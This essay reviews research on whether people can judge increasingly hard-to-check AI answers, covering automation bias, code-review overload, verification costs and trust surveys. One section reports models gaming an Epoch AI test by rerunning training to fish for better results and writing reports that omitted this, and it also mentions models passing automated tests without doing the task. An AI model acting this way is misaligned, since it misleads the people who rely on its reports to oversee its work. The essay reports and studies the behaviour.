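# Can human skepticism keep pace as AI-generated answers become harder to check?

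## What does useful skepticism toward an AI answer consist of?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions fluently on almost any subject, but some of their answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads just like a right one. Users therefore have to decide whether to accept each answer. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists and engineers studied the same decision in automated cockpits and found that people both follow faulty machines and ignore sound ones. Some plans for keeping advanced AI under control also depend on people judging its work.

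Researchers led by a pharmacist at Long Island University asked the free version of ChatGPT whether a patient can take the COVID-19 antiviral Paxlovid with verapamil, a medicine for high blood pressure. ChatGPT answered that there were no reports of an interaction, but the combination can push blood pressure too low. According to PR Newswire's *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023), only 10 of the 39 answers in the study were satisfactory. Eight answers came with references, and all eight included references that do not exist.

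That was an early model, and its mistake was false reassurance. A later one also raised false alarms. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave the September 2025 version of ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked for serious interactions only. Of its 726 warnings, 349 concerned drugs for which a standard reference checker listed no interaction. The model also missed 25 interactions that the checker rated as major. The checker can be wrong, so some of the 349 may be real hazards. Still, a reader who had learned to distrust only reassurance would have had no reason to question the false alarms.

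### Four steps

For the patient with two prescriptions, skepticism consists of four separate things, and any one of them can fail while the others succeed.

A patient who asks an AI about a pill must first suspect that the answer may be wrong, which is hard when it is fluent and welcome. The patient must then decide to check it, even if the pharmacy is closed, a search would take ten minutes, and the last twenty answers seemed fine. The patient must also be able to check, which depends on the time, money and expertise needed to find out whether the answer is right. A drug label that settles the question for a nurse may leave a layperson more confused. If the check turns up a problem, the patient must act on it by holding off on the pill and calling the doctor.

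An experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) shows that these steps are only loosely connected. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. There was a web search button below the chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages people opened. 82 people consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere, so the decision to check depended much more on the person's habits than on the answer.

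In this experiment, people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to open an outside website and much more likely to reject the chatbot's answer. This helped them when the answer was wrong but hurt them when it was right, and their suspicion was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

Checking didn't help much either. People who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, and those who consulted other AI tools were more accurate only where the first chatbot had been right. The questions probably explain part of this. Yazan and colleagues built most of them around conflicting sources, and for the chatbot's wrong answer they used the most common misleading answer in the search results. Someone who checked the web was therefore likely to find the same mistake. That person needed a better source or the skill to read the sources more closely, and more suspicion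 would not have helped.

### What to count

A person judging an AI answer can fail in two ways: overreliance, which is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance, which is rejecting a right one. Parasuraman and Riley drew a similar distinction in their 1997 work on automation, using the terms "misuse" and "disuse". In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is a behavior, regardless of how the person feels about the machine. They use the term more broadly, to include handing over decisions that a person ought to keep. The narrower definition has the advantage that experimenters can count instances of it.

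To avoid both accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, a person needs discrimination, measured as the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how experiments measure reliance on AI, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that also centers on telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. A person with blanket distrust accepts fewer AI answers, both right and wrong, without getting better at telling them apart.

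Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. User A accepts 95% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones. User B has grown wary and accepts 60% of each. User C accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers | Right answers rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
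| User A | 85.5 | 9.5 | 10% | 4.5 | 0 points |
| User B | 54 | 6 | 10% | 36 | 0 points |
| User C | 81 | 3 | 3.6% | 9 | 60 points |

User B accepts fewer wrong answers than User A, but only because B accepts fewer answers. An answer B accepts is exactly as likely to be wrong as one A accepts. Compared with A, B avoids 3.5 errors and gives up 31.5 right answers, or nine right answers for every error. Anyone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones gives up right answers at that rate, because it is the ratio of right to wrong answers in the pile. User C avoids 6.5 errors and gives up 4.5 right answers.

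Blanket distrust is sometimes reasonable. If one accepted error does more harm than nine right answers do good, a person who can't tell them apart does best to accept none. Drug interactions may well be such a case, so a patient who never asks a chatbot about medicines may be following a sensible rule. But this rule only covers when to avoid the tool, and doesn't help people who keep using it.

Real experiments produce the A-and-B pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications, which the researchers hoped would help people spot errors. People who saw the extra display followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong: they followed right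 advice 77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%, and overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time, down from 43.8%. Discrimination, the gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice, was about 12 points without the display and 13 with it. At 75% accuracy, about 22% of the advice people followed would be wrong in either case.

### Why trust is the wrong gauge

So falling trust in AI doesn't prove that people have become better skeptics. User B would report less trust than User A in any survey. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues found much the same pattern in real data. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and trust made no detectable difference to accuracy across all six questions.

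People's reports of their own checking are also a weak guide. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. About 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and Pyae found no detectable link between trust and checking. The browser records of Yazan and colleagues do show a strong link, with people who trusted chatbots less being more likely to open outside websites. These records deserve more weight because Pyae measured trust and checking with one survey item each, but the search button and the small payment for each question in that study of browser records may have pushed checking above its everyday level.

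### Automation bias, offloading and feedback

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. The term comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked with NASA in the 1990s on how people use automated aids in flight. They distinguished two errors it causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not point it out. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

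*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students did a simulated flying task, tracking a target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges never were. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

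The students trusted the aid less than it deserved, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. They still followed it into error, which is hard to explain if trust governs reliance. The aid also helped: students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, applies the same two errors to AI systems. The patient who believes a chatbot's false reassurance about Paxlovid commits the second error, while the patient who never thinks to ask about grapefruit juice because the chatbot didn't mention it may be committing the first.

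Automation bias is a tendency and overreliance is an outcome, so one can occur without the other. A person may carefully weigh all the available evidence and still accept a wrong answer because that evidence was poor.

Cognitive offloading is the broader practice of using an external aid to reduce one's own mental work on a task. Risko and Gilbert's review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives the example of setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Most offloading is harmless, and much of it is wise. The worry with AI is that people may hand over judging an answer as well as producing it, which the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

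Ground-truth feedback means learning, after acting on an answer, whether it was correct. Someone given a wrong bus time finds out within minutes, but a patient who takes both medicines and feels faint may blame the virus and never learn that the chatbot was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people learned to rely more on accurate assistants than on inaccurate ones only when they received such feedback.

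### Whose vigilance

Three different people appear in arguments about human checking, and evidence about one of them does not carry over automatically to the others.

An ordinary user asks for an answer and wants to get on with something. They suffer much of the harm if the answer is wrong, but nobody requires them to check it.

Professionals who sign off AI work have training and a duty to check it, and other people rely on their signature, but they can still trust it too readily. Ibrahim and colleagues point to lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that an AI had made up, and to programmers who accept AI-written code with security holes. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. That review covers older kinds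 of automation. Evidence on experts who use AI is limited despite the volume of research, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined tested novices.

A hired judge is someone an AI developer or research team pays to evaluate a model's answers. The judge usually has no use for the answers. If a developer trains a model on the judge's ratings, accepting a wrong answer can teach the model to produce more like it, so one mistake may affect many users. Hired judges matter most to scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a less capable judge.

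### What "keeping pace" would mean

Human skepticism keeps pace if the number and seriousness of the errors people accept do not grow as AI answers become harder to check. The number of accepted errors equals the number of answers people ask for, times the share of those answers that are wrong, times the share of wrong answers that people accept.

By this test, a user can keep pace while getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but can also fall behind by asking more questions. Suppose User C's chatbot improves so that only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, but the remaining errors are subtler and C now accepts 60% of them instead of 30%. C still accepts three errors per hundred answers. If C still accepts 90% of right answers, C's discrimination has fallen by half, from 60 points to 30, but C has kept pace because the chatbot makes fewer errors. If C then asks twice as many questions,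 as people tend to do with a tool that has improved, the number of errors C accepts doubles to six.

Errors can become more serious without becoming more frequent. Three wrong film dates matter less than one missed drug interaction, and people who have come to rely on a chatbot for film dates may go on to ask it about drugs. Drug questions also take a layperson more effort to check. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review which found that the harder it is to verify an automated system's output, the more likely people are to trust it unduly. If that holds for chatbots, people will tend to accept wrong answers more often as checking gets harder, and AI systems would have to make fewer or less serious errors just to keep harm from rising.

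## Why are AI answers becoming harder to check?

AI answers are becoming harder to check because people now give AI systems much larger and more specialized jobs, and often get back more work than they can read. The mistakes in that work may also be hard to spot. Many everyday answers are still as easy to check as they were before ChatGPT. Looking up the boiling point of ethanol, for example, takes no longer than it did then.

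### Longer and more expert tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete about half the time. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports time horizons on software tasks of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The best models are now well ahead of both. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubling every four months.

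Time horizon measures how long a task takes to do, but checking the result can be much quicker. A programmer can run a test on a day's worth of code in seconds. But a test catches only the errors its author anticipated, and models sometimes pass one without doing the task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's finding that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes were found on review to be illegitimate.

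Specialists find this work hard too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long a human would need for them. By November, the full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the work done by staff at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average, and grading them took more effort than it does on most standard benchmarks. A user who asks a chatbot for a business plan has the same grading problem, usually without an expert to help.

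### More output than reviewers can read

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI on output, they measured how each developer's monthly count changed after the developer started using AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

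Output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI increased a given developer's output by about 46%. The doubling also includes company-wide growth that they could not attribute to AI.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, leaving about twice as many per reviewer. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

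These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also tripled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

The reviewers kept up their effort. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. They also didn't approve AI-written pull requests more readily than others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

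It is less clear whether more mistakes got through. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. But reversals only reflect problems someone has noticed, and they miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so the pressure on reviewers may be milder elsewhere.

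### Errors with little pattern

A reviewer with too much to read could concentrate on the answers most likely to be wrong if there were a way to identify them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants. Given several chances, the same five scored 100%, so they sometimes failed questions they could answer.

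Arithmetic explains part of the drop. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with its errors falling at random, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. But errors this rare also take longer to find. Someone who checks answers at random must check an average of about 33 to find one error at 97% accuracy, compared with five at 80%. These figures don't account for the effect of rare errors on people's attention.

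A question's difficulty doesn't reliably predict whether an AI will answer it correctly. Kelly and colleagues point out that models capable of breakthroughs in mathematics still fail at questions like the one about the mugs, so users who assume that a system that can solve hard problems can also solve easy ones will sometimes be wrong. In the search button experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people's sense of which questions were hard for the chatbot was also a poor guide.

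The errors do have some pattern, though. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another benchmark of visual reasoning, sorted 8,573 failures from 24 models by cause. When five or more models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. Users could learn from this to double-check what a chatbot says about a picture, but they still wouldn't know which pictures it is likely to get wrong.

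Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so models probably fail less often on everyday questions. A person can check most of these answers at a glance. The benchmark is good evidence that errors turn up in unexpected places, but weaker evidence about errors in long expert work, which takes a lot of effort to check.

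### Polish is no longer a clue

Careful writing used to be some evidence of careful work because it took so long to produce. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that academic reviewers treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought and thorough description as a sign of thorough method, and that AI has made both effortless. Kostakos recommends that reviewers disregard the writing almost entirely. The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't establish how much polished writing still sways reviewers.

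For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) used an AI model to check 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January for 11 user behaviors that its researchers count as skilled use. About 12% of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or code. In those conversations, users gave more direction. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning.

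This does not seem to be because people simply accepted the first draft. Users were 9.7 percentage points more likely to refine the work when there was an artifact. Across the whole sample, people who refined the work were much more likely to question the reasoning.

Anthropic suggests three explanations for why people question artifacts less. Work that looks finished may seem to need no more questioning. People may request artifacts for tasks where facts matter less, such as designing an app's layout. Or they may check the work outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would mean that polish makes people less skeptical. The third is very plausible for code, since running it is the obvious test. Figures for documents alone would help, but Anthropic does not give them. The differences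 are also small, and they come from people who had fairly long conversations with one company's chatbot.

### Misleading accounts of the work

Someone who cannot check a result directly may rely on the AI's account of how it got there. Epoch AI could compare such accounts with what the models had actually done. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

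Fable 5 and Sol both wrote reports that implied success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some measurements, and Sol's omitted them. Both reports also described in detail mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods the models had drawn on.

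Owen and Bye note that the reports were not directly untrue. The problem was what they omitted, so a reader could have checked every sentence and still come away with the wrong impression. Finding the omissions required the transcripts, the experimental results and people who could interpret both, and the researchers ended up having to check every result. A layperson with only the report would have had little chance of noticing the problem. A fluent explanation can also raise confidence in an answer whether it is right or wrong.

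This was only one task, and both models did badly on it. Reports of successful work may be more accurate. It is also unclear how much the models were cheating and how much they were confused, though the effect on a reader of the report is much the same.

### Answers that are cheap to check

Some answers are far easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while with pencil and paper, but almost anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 times 97 equals 8,051.

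A much bigger example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long. Reading one line every second, nonstop, would take a person more than six months, and they could verify very little at that speed. But the proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

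People still have to verify that the formal statement matches what they meant, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of exactly one half. Someone who knows the subject must read the Lean version of that claim, and the definitions it rests on, to confirm that it matches the original hypothesis.

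Mismatches are easy to make. For example, Lean's standard mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, so a formula can mean something different there than in ordinary mathematics. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other can also be proved, whatever its conclusion. Experts must also check for extra unproved assumptions, which Lean can list. These checks take skill, but far less work than reading the proof.

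Very few questions people ask a chatbot have a formal statement. For ordinary facts, chatbots make checking easier in simpler ways. Pyae notes that a user can quickly compare an answer with outside sources, generate it again or ask for the reasoning, though the survey did not test how well these methods work. Asked what they always verify, 68% of respondents chose facts, 52% numbers and 48% work-related output. If those reports are accurate, people check facts the most, and facts are often the easiest to check.

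A quick check helps only if the second source does not share the first one's mistake. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, models often failed the same visual tasks for the same reason, which gives some reason to worry about using one AI to check another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, is more encouraging. It found that 81.8% of the criticisms raised only by AI reviewers were correct. But pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. An AI check can therefore catch things that people miss, but a second AI is likely to add less than a second person.

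### Classifying answers by verification cost

How hard skepticism is to practice depends heavily on what a check would take.

| Verification cost | Examples | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | The factors of 8,051; a museum's opening hours | A minute or two and a calculator or reliable website |
| Costly to check | A statistic in a news article; a summary of a long report | Hours, the original material and some skill |
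| Checkable only by experts or machines | Whether a patient with kidney disease can combine two drugs; a 17-million-line proof | Professional training or specialized software |
| Knowable only from later outcomes | Whether to take a job; which research direction to pursue | Months or years |

How hard an answer is to check depends on the person and the tools as well as the answer. For example, a health report might claim that people with two COVID-19 vaccinations consistently had a lower risk of death than those with one or none. To check this against the evidence, a reader has to get the dataset and compare the right groups, which most readers won't do. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that puts the dataset, an AI checker and charting tools beside the article. When 22 people tried it, some started with the AI's verdict and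 confirmed it by hand, while others started by hand or used both side by side. They relied mainly on charts to check the AI. Tools like this could make many statistics easy to check if the publisher has released the data.

One piece of AI work can also fall into several classes. Anyone can see whether a new app opens, but it may take an expert to tell whether it stores passwords safely, and whether the next team can maintain it will become clear only later. A user who runs the app has checked only the easiest part to check.

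AI systems also seem to improve more slowly where results are hard to check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can score the attempts. According to Newsroom America, the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models may therefore be weakest on some of the questions where users are least likely to catch a mistake.

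Waiting for the outcome does not always show whether an answer was right, either. Someone who takes a job on a chatbot's advice will know in a year whether they like it, but not whether they would have been happier in the job they turned down.

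## Why might people be expected to adapt?

Long before AI, people relied on claims they could not check. Few patients can verify a diagnosis, and few drivers can tell whether a repair was necessary. But people can notice when an explanation is inconsistent, ask for reasons, and stop going to a mechanic whose repairs don't last. Optimists expect people to treat chatbots the same way, and a serious theory supports this expectation.

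### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from other people. Listeners gain a lot from what others tell them, but speakers sometimes gain by misleading them. If listeners believed everything, liars would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. People still listen to each other, so they probably filter what they hear. Sperber and colleagues think the main danger comes from speakers' interests and dishonesty, and much less from their incompetence.

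Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the paper, developed the idea in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where he calls it "open vigilance". It is open because the same mechanisms that keep bad information out also let good information in. Mercier's summary in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) is that people reject a message that clashes with what they already believe unless the source has earned their trust or gives good arguments.

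Suppose a neighbor says that the bridge into town is closed. Someone who drove over it an hour ago will doubt this. They may change their mind if the neighbor works for the roads department, or explains that an inspector has just found a crack. They will be less convinced if the neighbor runs the ferry and would profit from the closure.

Some of this checking seems to be automatic. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) cites experiments in which people read more slowly when a claim contradicted something they knew, even though their task required them to ignore the contradiction.

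Mercier uses the theory to explain why mass persuasion mostly fails. A propagandist who addresses millions of strangers has rarely earned their trust and can't answer each person's objections, so the message tends to persuade only those who already half agreed. The University of New England's *Not Born Yesterday*, a summary of a talk by Mercier, gives examples ranging from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. Mercier regards false confessions and quack medicine as failures of mechanisms that otherwise work well. A critic at the blog Traditions of Conflict agrees in *Book Review* that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but doubts that deception is as rare or unsuccessful as Mercier believes.

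Mercier's argument about propaganda, even if correct, provides little evidence about chatbots. A chatbot talks to one person at a time and can answer every objection. Its users also often ask because they don't know the answer, so they have no existing belief that a wrong answer would contradict. The optimistic case therefore has to rest on the vigilance mechanisms themselves.

### Aversion and appreciation

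People can judge machines harshly for their mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to stake their pay on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person, in one task about how well business students would do. The model was more accurate. But people who had watched it forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human.

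Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). When people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph or predicted how a song would do in the charts, they relied more on the same advice if they believed it came from an algorithm. Experienced professional forecasters relied on the algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

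The two findings are compatible because the people in Logg's experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People seem to trust an algorithm at first, but much less once they see it err.

People in Dietvorst's experiments gave up a machine forecaster after seeing its errors, which suggests that people don't trust machines unconditionally. But the machine was the better forecaster, so their reaction was closer to blanket distrust than to good judgment about when to trust it. They could also see its errors because the researchers showed them the true results, whereas a chatbot user often never learns the true result.

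### Spotting AI-written text

Some people have learned to recognize AI-written text without formal training. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust...* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) had nine paid freelancers judge whether articles came from a person or an AI. The articles were in batches, each with 30 from publications such as *National Geographic* and 30 that an AI had written to the same headlines.

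The four freelancers who did not use language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles in the first batch, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at an average of 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used language models for writing, flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. Over five batches, the majority vote of these five correctly classified 299 of 300 articles, although nobody told them which ones they had got wrong.

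The heavy users had probably been getting feedback for months before the experiment. Anyone who asks ChatGPT for a paragraph knows that an AI wrote it, so every request supplies a labeled example of AI writing. But the request doesn't reveal whether the paragraph is true, and a false one may have the same style. Heavy use can therefore make someone excellent at recognizing AI-generated text without making them any better at judging whether its claims are true.

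Individuals were also less reliable than the group. One of the five, who relied heavily on spotting words ChatGPT often uses, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch where Claude wrote the AI articles. Another caught only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model, and none when the researchers instructed it to write more like a human. An ordinary user doesn't have the group vote that made up for these lapses.

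Later studies suggest that most people haven't learned to tell AI text from human text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated news texts by humans and six language models, and their ratings did not distinguish the two. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges picked which documents seemed human, but their choices did not correlate with whether the writers had used AI. According to the research summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), training raised accuracy to only about 55% in work on GPT-3, an early model.

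The exception is *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), in which two raters did well at spotting AI-written survey answers. The researchers think this was mostly because respondents weren't trying to hide their use of AI, and they expect the method to work "if only for the moment".

### What people say about trust

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February. In the survey, 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30 were the age group most likely both to use chatbots (66%) and to expect a negative effect (48%).

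People's opinions of AI's effect on society may differ from their opinions of its answers, though. Gottfried and colleagues don't report how much users trust what chatbots tell them, but 45% of non-users said distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a major reason they don't use them. These skeptics, about 23% of all adults, respond by avoiding chatbots altogether. Among users, 58% said that chatbots help how informed they are and 10% said that chatbots hurt it. This shows that most users are satisfied, but someone who had absorbed a lot of wrong answers might also feel well informed.

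Software developers are closer to professional reviewers, since many of them are responsible for the code they accept. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 46% of surveyed developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share using or planning to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%. Favorable views of AI tools fell from 72% to 60%, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

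In 2026 the trend appeared to reverse. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31% in 2025, but the answer options had changed between the two surveys.

| Answer in 2026 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
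| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

The 87% combines every answer except outright distrust and "not sure". In 2025, developers instead reported whether they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (ADTmag, 2026). A developer who distrusted AI in 2025 could therefore say in 2026 that they trust it when they can easily verify the output, without having changed their mind. The share with a favorable view is easier to compare, and it rose only from 60% to 62%. Our World in Data also points out that the respondents are not a random sample of developers, because frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey.

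The most popular answer in Stack Overflow's 2026 figures is a sensible policy, but it offers little help with work that is hard to verify. The figures also don't show how often the developers who chose it verify anything.

### Why distrust may not change behavior

People who say they distrust AI are usually thinking of AI in general, but at work or at home they face a particular answer that looks fine. Kubsch points out that questionnaires are poor at detecting when people fail to question such an answer, because someone who never thought to doubt it has nothing to report.

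People also compare a chatbot with the alternatives. A patient who thinks a chatbot is unreliable may still prefer it to waiting three weeks for an appointment. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes that people who see other humans as biased or unreliable may turn to AI because it seems more neutral or competent. If so, growing suspicion of experts and institutions could make people rely more on AI even if their opinion of it didn't improve.

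Some people have little choice. The software company that asked its engineers to double their output with AI gave those who doubted it little opportunity to act on their doubts.

Distrust can also lead people to check AI's answers more without using AI less. In a pulse survey by Stack Overflow (2026), developers named lack of trust in the results as the top barrier to learning with AI (38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users). Only 1% of respondents relied on AI alone, and 58% used it together with technical documentation. But these figures are self-reported, and people who use two sources may not compare them. Skitka's students also had a second source, their gauges, and still made errors by following the automated aid.

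### Does an AI answer supply the right cues?

Kubsch accepts that people are hard to fool in ordinary conversation but argues that this doesn't carry over to AI. Human speakers have interests that a listener can weigh, and they lose credibility if their confidence proves misplaced. A language model can sound just like a trustworthy speaker without having such interests or risking its credibility. The argument is theoretical, and Kubsch notes that nobody has yet properly measured how vigilant people are when an AI is confidently wrong. The argument holds up better for some cues than for others.

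Users with relevant **prior knowledge** can use it to check an AI's claims as well as they can a person's. Kubsch imagines a student asking why a dropped ball bounces lower each time. If the AI replies that each bounce simply uses up energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will object. The AI might instead reply that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so a little of its energy is lost. To reject that, the student must realize that gravity does an equal amount of positive work as the ball falls back.

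A student who can't work this out may still notice that the explanation doesn't connect to anything they know. Kubsch thinks the student should then ask someone who can check, or leave the question open. The danger is that the student will instead accept the explanation because its vocabulary is impressive. The patient asking about Paxlovid and verapamil is worse off than the student, because most people know nothing about either drug that would contradict a wrong answer.

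Arguments have the same limits. A chatbot will supply as many as the user wants, and a user who knows the subject can find the flaws. Someone new to the subject can't easily tell what has been left out, and omissions were the main problem with the research reports that Epoch AI examined.

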